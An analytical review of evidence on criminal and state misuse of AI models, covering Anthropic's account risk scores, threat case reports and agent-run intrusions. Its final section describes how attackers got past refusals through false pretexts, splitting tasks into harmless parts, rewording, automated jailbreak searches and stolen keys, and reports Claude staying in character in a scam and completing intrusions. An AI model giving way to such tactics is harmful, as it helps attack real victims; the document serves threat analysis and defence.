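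Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. If someone deliberately writes working malware with Claude but investigators know of no victim, multiplying could give a score of zero, while adding could give up to 70. Adding makes sense for a company that wants to catch the malware's author early. But it can also give an inexperienced user who creates a dangerous exploit by accident the same score as a determined criminal with ordinary malware. Guru and colleagues stress that the score shows how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

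It also doesn't estimate what each person could have done without Claude, so it doesn't measure uplift, although they sometimes interpret it that way.

### What the accounts did

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it inside a network they had already broken into.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences by any technique | 84.4% |
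| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% |

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them. The selection of accounts may have inflated this figure. A long session with a coding agent leaves a detailed record of commands and files, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for ransomware, gets a refusal and loses the account leaves little to analyse. Criminals who hide their purpose well are probably missing from the sample too, either because Anthropic never caught them or because investigators couldn't tell what they were doing.

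The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a compromised network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found that no other technique predicted a high score better. The scoring itself may explain part of this, since they describe such techniques as carrying the highest risk weight per actor. Some of the other differences rest on very few cases. For example, the highest-risk accounts were three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude for remote access services, but fewer than 12 accounts in total did so.

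The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the campaign's agent scaffold, the software around the model that let it carry out many steps with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation, so it doesn't add to the technique count.

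Skill made little difference to how many techniques users tried. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now does work for novices that used to require expertise. This is plausible, but the study has no comparable group of novices working without AI. Claude also graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who delegates a task in a few words may look like a beginner.

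### How strong is the evidence of escalation?

The rise in risk ratings is too large to be due to chance. If each half-year contributed about 416 accounts, random variation would typically move the difference between them by three or four percentage points, but the observed difference is 22.6 points.

The recorded behaviour changed much less than the ratings. The most common techniques stayed nearly the same, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. Account discovery (finding which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the technique family that includes writing malware fell by 12%. These changes are consistent with a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold increase in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher. The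 accounts that used Claude to move through compromised networks are also too few to explain that increase, since even if all 54 fell in the second half, they would make up only about 13% of that half's accounts.

Guru and colleagues could reply that the catalogue misses the automation that matters most. That may be true, but the evidence for escalation would then come mainly from the score, which is harder for outsiders to check than the list of techniques.

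A small rise in scores can also produce a large rise in the share above a cut-off if many accounts lie close to it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average must rise by about 0.6 standard deviations for the share to go from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the standard deviation were, say, ten points, that would be six points out of 100. A slightly higher grade for skill, a few more points for the interface and a somewhat better record of the consequences could add up to that.

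Better detection is the most obvious alternative explanation, and Guru and colleagues concede that it may have contributed. How much better would it have to be? The odds that an account in the sample has a higher rating depend on two things:

odds in the sample = odds among all malicious accounts × (h / l)

Here h is the chance that an account of medium risk or higher enters the sample, and l is the same chance for a low-risk account. An account enters only if it is caught and leaves enough detail. The odds that an account in the sample was medium risk or higher rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, or 2.5-fold. If h rose from 20% to 50% while l stayed the same, that would account for the whole increase without any change among the criminals.

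Anthropic's detection did change, though it is unknown whether it changed that much. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is now expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. The expansion is sensible, but because of it, a repeat of the study would probably find more high-risk accounts even if criminals behaved as before.

Claude's part in the grading adds further uncertainty. It rated technical skill, and the classifiers that contributed to the impact scores are probably Claude models too, since Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's misuse classifiers that way. If Anthropic used newer versions for later accounts, the standard may have drifted. Guru and colleagues found that removing the skill grade hardly changed the ranking of the accounts (a rank correlation of 0.96). This supports the ranking of which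 accounts are riskiest, but it does not show that the increase between the two halves would remain without the skill grade, because a grader who gave everyone slightly higher scores in the second half would leave most of the ranking intact.

The interface could have had a similar effect. Claude Code was new when the study began, and if its share of the accounts grew during the year, scores would have risen for that reason alone. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk profiles between users of the chat window, the programming interface and the coding tools, which suggests the effect was small. But at most about 170 accounts did not use Claude Code, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few points.

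Some of the evidence favours Anthropic's interpretation. The median number of techniques per account didn't rise in the second half, though it should have if investigators had simply recorded more about each account. AI agents also improved during the year, so we would expect at least some criminals to have given them more to do. A real shift towards live attacks seems likely, but the 1.7-fold figure is not a reliable measure of its size.

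### Telling criminals and detectors apart

The most direct way for Anthropic to test its claim would be to keep one version of its detection system unchanged and run it alongside each new version. If the old system also found a growing share of high-risk accounts, better detection could not explain the increase, though criminals who learned to evade the old system would distort the result. Running today's system on last year's traffic would be quicker, but Anthropic would need to still have that traffic, and it keeps traffic on its strongest models for only 30 days.

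It could also compare accounts by how it found them. A new classifier has no direct effect on tips from other companies or the police. If accounts found through tips had become riskier as fast as those found by software, a change among criminals would be the more likely explanation. Publishing the number of cyber bans in each half, and the share with enough detail to study, would show whether the selection had changed.

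A random sample of all accounts would avoid most of the selection problem, but it would include few attackers because they are rare. If one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, a sample of a million would contain about ten. It would be more practical to sample suspicious accounts heavily and ordinary ones lightly, then weight the results to represent all users.

Experts could test the grading by removing the dates from the summaries, mixing the two halves and scoring them again. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently do this. Critics quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the company's report on the November 2025 campaign had no ATT&CK mapping and little that others could verify. The 2026 study includes a mapping, but Anthropic anonymised the accounts, so outsiders still can't check it against the original activity.

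### Why bans do not measure adoption

Anthropic's totals for bans of all kinds show how much enforcement can vary. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and the number has since both fallen and risen sharply.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
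| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Misuse is unlikely to have fallen by more than a third in early 2025 and then grown eightfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also changed the grounds it listed for bans. In August 2025 it listed only violations of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025), but five months later it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves (Anthropic, 2026). Mistaken bans appear to have become more common too, since about 11% of appeals succeeded in the latest period (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 3% in the previous half-year.

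These totals include every kind of violation, so they are a poor measure of cybercrime. The study's sample is small by comparison. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025, roughly 2,600 for each account in the study.

Even an exact count of cyber bans would not give a rate of adoption. Roughly, the number of bans is a product of five quantities:

bans = N × a × s × k × d

The number of banned accounts is N × a × s × k × d, where N is the number of active cybercriminals, a is the share who use AI, s is the share of those AI users who use this developer's models, k is the average number of accounts each of them opens, and d is the share of those accounts that the developer bans. The rate of adoption is a, but the developer knows only the product. Bans could fall while adoption rose if strict safeguards drove criminals to open-weight models.

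One person can use a very large number of accounts, so the 832 accounts may not represent 832 attackers, although Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) describes a single campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT, in which OpenAI identified more than 15,000 accounts, though this was not ordinary cybercrime.

Other developers' figures do not supply the missing data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests, but none for banned accounts. OpenAI reports its enforcement actions in the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions and that the suspensions category includes warnings. It also cautions that the data may not be comparable with data from other services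 or years.

Google has published a count of groups instead of accounts. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* reports that hacking groups from Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries had used Gemini. Google said the groups became more productive but developed no new capabilities. The research covered 2024, according to TechTarget, so it doesn't include the kind of coding agents that dominate Anthropic's sample. Counting groups avoids duplicate accounts, but it leaves out ordinary criminals and doesn't distinguish a group that tried Gemini once from one that used it every day. In February 2026, Google (2026) again described threat actors using AI for purposes including phishing and malware, and said it had disabled the associated accounts.

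Microsoft (2026) says that every hour it blocks 1.6 million attempts to create fake accounts. This is the company's closest comparable figure, but it covers Microsoft's services in general, not misuse of its AI.

Adding up the developers' counts would not give an accurate total, even if they used the same definitions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation. One attack could therefore appear in three companies' figures, or in none if each company saw only a part that looked harmless.

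Developers are even more selective about which cases they describe in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Such reports can show that criminals have used AI in a particular way by a particular date, but not how many of them do.

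## Case reports and the speed of adoption

Case reports cover far fewer attackers than account statistics do, but they describe what each attacker did and roughly when. Many come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which studies malware samples, misuse of Gemini, and break-ins investigated by Google's security subsidiary Mandiant. In these reports, attackers went from asking a chatbot for help in early 2024 to having AI agents do most of the work of an intrusion by late 2026.

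| Published | Reporter | Actor | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | State-linked | Research, simple scripts and phishing texts |
| January 2025 | Google | State-linked | Higher productivity, no new capabilities |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Criminal | A coding agent breaks into networks for extortion |
| November 2025 | Google | Partly state-linked | Malware calls a language model while it runs |
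| November 2025 | Anthropic | State-linked | Agents do most of the work in an espionage campaign |
| May 2026 | Google | Criminal | An exploit for a flaw unknown to the vendor |
| September 2026 | Google | Probably criminal | Credential theft built and launched in under six hours |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Both | Agents run large parts of many separate operations |
| November 2026 | Google | Unclear | A system turns security patches into attacks |

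These are publication dates, and much of the activity took place months earlier.

### Criminals

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and chose which files to take. It studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal set the goals and supplied a file of preferred methods, but left many tactical decisions to Claude.

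Anthropic could see these sessions in its own product, but it published simulated examples instead of the originals and does not say how many victims paid. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent could do this work, but not that the work was profitable.

The same report describes a seller in the UK who had advertised ransomware on dark-web forums since January 2025 for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes the seller could not have written the encryption or the evasion features without Claude. Anyone can check the advertisements, but they don't show whether anybody bought the product. In another case, a Russian-speaking developer knew Windows well but relied on Claude to write much of the malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, so the malware may already have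 been spreading, but malware authors also upload their own files to see whether scanners catch them.

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's vendor does not yet know about. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent cybercriminals were planning together to use the exploit against many targets at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google alerted the vendor and thinks this may have prevented the attack, though The Next Web reported as fact that it did.

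Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used AI, but it bases this on the exploit itself because it does not think they used Gemini. The script contained many tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of language models. Google also argues that models are good at finding this kind of flaw, in which the developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security rule. Older scanning tools tend to miss such flaws because they look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

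The invented score is strong evidence that a model wrote the script, since a person would have little reason to make one up for a private tool. The evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker, because people also find logical mistakes by reading code, and someone who found this one could have asked a model to write the exploit.

A case from the second quarter of 2026 has better evidence. CyberInsider reports that a financially motivated attacker used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. The operation compromised thousands of credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The agents did the scanning and harvesting. Troubleshooting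 and network address changes also ran without an operator.

Mandiant traced this campaign by investigating an actual intrusion, so the case does not depend on what someone typed into a chatbot. The six hours probably understate the total effort, because the attacker had already broken in and prepared some of the agents' instructions.

In September 2026, Anthropic described several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, they used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.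 The attackers often gave the agents only a general goal and did not understand the victim's systems themselves. Across the cases in this report, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

A lone French-speaking activist used similar methods in spring 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. Agents did reconnaissance and reviewed code, and Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw. The activist then built a search engine for the stolen data and published it on the dark web, where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

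### State-linked groups

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for research, simple scripts and phishing messages. In January 2025, Google found that such groups had become more productive with Gemini but gained no new capabilities. In both reports, the models mostly answered questions or wrote text and code, and people carried out the attacks. The companies could report only on accounts they had connected to known groups, so they would have missed any group that hid its identity well.

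Around the time of Google's finding, a Chinese actor was using Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure. Anthropic reported the campaign in August 2025. The actor used Claude for advice, programming and analysis across 12 of the 14 attack tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and appears to have compromised large telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic's investigators found the activity through a one-off search, not an automatic alert.

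The November 2025 campaign went much further. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People selected the targets and stepped in at a few important points, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to active attack. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work, so people still had to check its results.

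Critics complained that outsiders could verify little of this. A company that sells AI models also has some interest in making them look powerful. The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret, because an agent that sends thousands of requests can do most of the steps while a person makes the few decisions that determine success. Later cases, especially the credential theft that Mandiant investigated, make the account more plausible but do not confirm the details of the original campaign.

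Google's reports from early 2026 show many state-linked groups still using models in simpler ways. According to iAfrica, the Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to research targets and create convincing false identities, while the Chinese group APT31 used AI to analyse software flaws. IT Pro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that state-backed groups had come to rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims.

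By May, some state-backed groups were automating more of their work. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. But SiliconANGLE reports that another alleged Chinese group tried to use Gemini to design an automated attack system and did not manage to build it.

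Anthropic's most detailed state-linked case, from September 2026, concerns a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with Russian intelligence. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. AI agents prepared phishing campaigns, ran commands inside victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected the group's malware, agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

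A person chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions when the automated process needed refining. Anthropic could observe the operator's use of Claude. Part of the case also has outside support, because Microsoft had independently described in July 2026 how the group reached hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi providers. Anthropic argues that the automatic rebuilding shifts the burden onto defenders, but says only that it could outpace them "at least in theory".

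The same report shows how hard it can be to tell state attackers from others. Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, used Claude for reconnaissance of foreign governments and to research flaws in security products. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the documents the operators collected matched state priorities. Yet they concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, and one of the students was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company. They may have worked for the state, hoped to sell to it or wanted to impress an employer.

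### Malware that calls a model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that use a language model to write some of their instructions while running, instead of carrying them all as ordinary malware does. Because the generated code can change each time, a scanner that looks for known patterns may miss it. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* counts at least five families with AI features in Google's findings and links some of them to the Russian group APT28 and the North Korean group UNC1069.

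Google called the technique "nascent" and later described PROMPTFLUX as an experiment. A malware sample can show that somebody built such a tool, but not that it worked better than ordinary malware. Malware that calls a commercial model also has a weakness, because the model's developer can disable the account it uses.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET first identified in February 2026, gets round this by letting its operators replace the account details remotely. The program sends a description of the phone's screen to a small Gemini model, which returns instructions about where to tap or swipe to reach a goal set by a person. Google examined the program's code, disabled the assets connected with it, and found no apps containing it in its official store.

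In other cases, AI helped to write the malware but played no part once it was running. Russia-linked attackers used two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code that Google thinks a model wrote to disguise the programs' purpose. For example, LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. CANFAIL even had comments marking which parts of its code had no use. Like the invented score in the zero-day exploit, these comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't show how much time AI saved the attackers.

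### Automatic attacks on patched software

On 16 November 2026, Google reported a system called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) attributes it to Russian-speaking hackers, who could be a criminal gang or a state service. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detail on how it worked. exploit_agent monitored popular web applications for security updates, identified the flaw each update repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it at systems that had not yet installed the update.

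Google found exploit_agent on a server that the attackers had left exposed. Investigators could therefore examine the tool itself, which is stronger evidence than a set of prompts. The attackers only needed to exploit known flaws before people updated their software. Their speed made them less stealthy, and Otto reports that such tools leave conspicuous traces.

Someone had to build the attack system, start it and benefit from the results, so the headline phrase "no human in the loop" is true only of the steps between the update and the attack. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

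Companies also disagree about what counts as autonomous. On 8 September, Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. The same month, Anthropic described operations in which agents had worked for hours or days with minimal human input. Both statements can be true if Google required the whole attack to run without human input and Anthropic did not.

The November report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), looks beyond that one system and describes threat actors as increasingly moving from basic prompts to groups of autonomous agents. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that both criminals and state-linked groups were doing so. Many attackers don't have to build such a system from scratch. Two weeks earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's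 *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had warned that attackers were breaking into systems using agent frameworks designed for security testing.

### Fraud and scams

In the published fraud cases, criminals often used AI for the programming and administration behind a scheme. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone on a Russian-language forum had used Claude to sort data stolen from people's computers and build profiles of the victims' interests and habits. Another criminal used Claude Code to build a shop for stolen payment cards that switched automatically between three services that check whether a card still works. The report also covers a romance scam bot and a service that sold false identities. iAfrica reported that by early 2026, criminals were using AI-generated web pages in a phishing kit called COINBAIT.

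The September 2026 cases were more automated. One Russian-speaking criminal ran bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, completed the identity checks and stored the accounts for later use. The same person sent victims to a fake verification site that passed their details to the real one. Once a victim had completed the real identity check, the criminal took over the verified session. A ShinyHunters affiliate ran a card shop with a map that showed buyers where each victim lived. Anthropic also found a network of fake dating apps.

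North Korea's fraudulent remote workers are the clearest state-linked example. They use false identities to get technology jobs at foreign companies, and their wages help fund the country's weapons programmes. The workers applied for jobs, attended interviews and dealt with employers themselves, but used Claude to prepare answers, write code and draft messages. Anthropic found many of their accounts by following up public reports and tips from partners. About 61% of their activity was work on websites and user interfaces, 26% was other programming and 10% was interview preparation.

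Anthropic concludes that these workers depended completely on AI. Some apparently needed help with basic debugging or with understanding a smiley in a colleague's message. This is evidence that they depended on AI for at least part of the job, since an employer would probably notice if they suddenly had to work without it. However, Claude's logs contain only the tasks that people brought to Claude, which makes the workers look less capable than they are. A better test would be whether they kept their jobs after Anthropic banned their accounts.

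Commercial and political deception can look much like ordinary office work. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. People chose the political angle, apparently to suit whoever was paying. Although Claude made the articles easy to produce, most attracted little real attention.

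Case reports probably underrepresent simple scams, which leave investigators less evidence than network break-ins do. Victims may never learn that AI wrote the messages. The larger number of detailed hacking cases therefore doesn't show that hackers adopted AI sooner or more widely than scammers did.

### How long adoption took

The interval between a capability's release and the first report of its misuse has three parts:

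observed lag = time to first use + time to detection + time to publication

The next table counts from the month in which a developer released or publicly demonstrated the capability to the month of the first report.

| Capability | Starting point | First report of misuse | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent that can run an intrusion | Claude Code preview, February 2025 | Extortion operation, August 2025 | 6 months |
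| AI that finds unknown software flaws | Google's Big Sleep agent, November 2024 | Criminal zero-day exploit, May 2026 | 18 months |
| A Gemini model that other software can call | Gemini programming interface, December 2023 | PROMPTFLUX, November 2025 | 23 months |
| A small, fast Gemini 2.5 model | General release, July 2025 | PROMPTSPY, February 2026 | 7 months |

In the extortion case, the criminal was running intrusions with Claude Code about five months after its preview. This is the most useful estimate of how quickly criminals adopt new tools, because the activity took place shortly before publication and so detection and reporting added little to the lag. The 18-month lag for the zero-day exploit is harder to interpret because Google demonstrated Big Sleep in 2024 but did not sell it, so criminals had to wait for a sufficiently capable model that they could use. Counting from that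 model's release would give a shorter lag.

In the two malware cases, the measured adoption time depends heavily on the starting point. Google reported PROMPTFLUX 23 months after software could first call Gemini, but PROMPTSPY used a particular model that had been generally available for only seven months. The longer figure may reflect how long attackers took to find it worthwhile to have malware call a model. The shorter one suggests that they can switch to newer models fairly quickly once they have a working design.

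The best starting point for estimating how quickly methods spread from states to other actors is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public in November. By September 2026, about a year after detection and ten months after publication, Anthropic said these methods had spread to every class of actor it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The activist's campaign in spring 2026 came roughly six to eight months after detection, so at least one individual was using similar methods well before Anthropic described the wider spread.

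Criminals and the Chinese group could have arrived at similar methods independently. The extortion operation of summer 2025, which came to light before the espionage campaign, already used an agent to break into networks, though with more human direction. Criminals and spies had access to the same coding agents, and publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI supplied much of the software needed to coordinate those agents.

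The cases support the claim that small groups can now automate work that once needed a team. They do not show that a lone activist can match an intelligence service at choosing valuable targets, staying hidden for years or using what it steals. They therefore do not establish Anthropic's broader conclusion, repeated in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers.

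### Why the first sighting comes late

The observed lag is an upper bound on the time to first use, because none of its three parts can be negative, but it can be far too high. Anthropic's Vietnam case covered nine months of activity before the company described it. In October 2024, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign, but it did not report this until August 2025. The six-hour credential theft took place between April and June 2026, and Google reported it on 8 September, between ten weeks and five months later.

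The interval between two reports can mislead in the same way. Google reported on exploit_agent only ten weeks after saying it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline. Attackers might have built the system in those weeks, or it might have been running before September on a server Google had not yet found.

Even the 18-month upper bound holds only if the reporter has interpreted the case correctly. If a person found the flaw behind the May 2026 exploit and AI only wrote the script, criminals might not have used AI to find unknown flaws by then, and 18 months would not be an upper bound on how long they took to do so.

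An absence of reported misuse is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the operations it reported for December 2025 to August 2026. Fable 5 came out in June, so the report covers less than three months of its use. Strong safeguards may have kept criminals away, or investigators may have needed more time to find misuse. The attackers in these cases also accomplished a lot with older Claude models, which gave them less reason to try to get past Fable's safeguards.

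The first sighting of a practice doesn't show how common it is, because a single user can produce it. Suppose there are 10,000 active cybercriminals. If 0.1% of them use a new technique and investigators catch one in ten of those users, the expected number of sightings is one. If 10% use it and investigators catch one in a thousand, the expected number is still one, although adoption is a hundred times higher.

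John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in September 2026 that one could assume every threat actor was using AI "in some capacity" (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). This is the broadest estimate of adoption and a sensible assumption for planning defences, but it is not a measurement and does not separate trying AI from using it routinely. In May, Google had described research and troubleshooting as the most common uses among malicious actors, as they are among ordinary users. The autonomous attacks that fill the case reports may therefore be a small part of what criminals do with AI, even if they cause a much larger share of the harm.

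## How attackers get access and deal with refusals

Most offenders in the published threat reports lied about who they were, asked for a task in harmless-looking parts, hid behind other people's accounts or moved to a model that refused less. These methods are simpler than those in laboratory experiments, where software may try thousands of disguised prompts until one works. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that threat actors had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of frontier models. That statement was about attacks on companies' AI systems, so it is only indirect evidence about customers who misuse a chatbot.

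The attack most like laboratory methods came from another AI developer. Anthropic reports that this company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find ones that made it reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. It wanted the reasoning for distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Attackers outside the laboratory therefore do run automated searches for jailbreaks, at least when they have specialist staff and a commercial reason to persist. Ordinary criminals may run them too without appearing in threat reports, which are unlikely to include jailbreaks that evade monitoring.

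### Pretexts and harmless-looking parts

Users can easily lie about who they are or why they want help. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that state-linked hackers posed as security specialists while they looked for flaws in network equipment. Anthropic reports that a user in China who wanted help with a naval weapons system told Claude they worked for an American defence manufacturer. An Istanbul company presented its election manipulation platform as a defence against disinformation.

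Some operations gave the model little reason to refuse. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was charging users who believed they were talking to real people. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

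When Claude refused, some users reworded the request. Claude declined to write a weekly report for a Chinese user linked to the security services, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. Researchers automate this kind of iterative refinement.

Splitting a task also worked in practice, as Glukhov and colleagues had predicted. An Iranian user developing malware and phishing pages got refusals to nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the user divided the work into ordinary web development tasks, though it gives no success rate for them. A group in Yemen used the same approach to develop rocket guidance software. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

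These methods need less technical skill than most jailbreaks in laboratory studies, but more knowledge of the task. The Yemeni group already had relevant expertise and hardware, so it knew which pieces to ask for.

### Accounts that hide the user

Many attackers also need to regain access to a model after a ban, or to use it from a country where the developer doesn't offer it. Some open many accounts. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 for distillation. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second set.

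Attackers can use software to do much of the registration. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed one Chinese-linked group trying to automate sign-ups for premium accounts and another pooling accounts from several developers. In one month, Okta, a company that sells identity checks, saw more than 105,000 attempts from 251 internet addresses to sign up for free trials of an AI video service (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*).

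Other attackers steal API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid account, or session tokens, which keep a person logged in. The French-speaking activist who attacked political organisations used only stolen keys for a month. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run AI models at the owner's expense, and that the activity looks like the owner's.

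A stolen key mainly weakens account monitoring and bans. Refusal training and classifiers still apply, so the thief may still need a pretext or a jailbreak. A reseller can mix many customers' requests in one account and spread a single customer's requests over many accounts, which makes it harder to piece together a harmful task from its parts. The developer also has to distinguish the thief from a legitimate business before blocking access.

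### What the market sells

Demand for stolen access rose sharply in 2026. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), Google's September report found that average marketplace prices for AI credentials had more than doubled during the year. These included credentials for Gemini, Claude and several coding tools. The price rise doesn't show how many criminals use AI, because many buyers may just want a discount. Faster bans could also have raised prices by making working credentials scarcer.

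Stolen credentials seem plentiful. In August, criminals released data on Telegram that had been stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta examined the data, and Kirk reports that it contained thousands of valid session tokens for major technology and AI services, as well as dozens of valid API keys.

Resellers offer access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. One of them relied on promotional credits from a cloud provider and had nearly 900 active users. Another pooled stolen keys and sold supposedly unlimited access for about $60 a month, according to *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of an investigation by Google and Mandiant. That service left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Someone who loses access through such a service can replace it cheaply because a third party pays for the computing.

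Buyers don't always get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check based on their answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers with the official GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave answers different enough to be suspicious, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and a changed setting could also alter the answers without a change of model. But the study left out services that accept only cryptocurrency, so it may have missed the least reputable sellers.

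Many customers of unofficial resellers are not criminals. Zhang and colleagues found these resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers, mostly by authors in places such as China, where official access is restricted. A harmful answer from a reseller is poor evidence that someone has broken the advertised model's safeguards. In the same researchers' tests, some resold models scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official version, while others scored lower.

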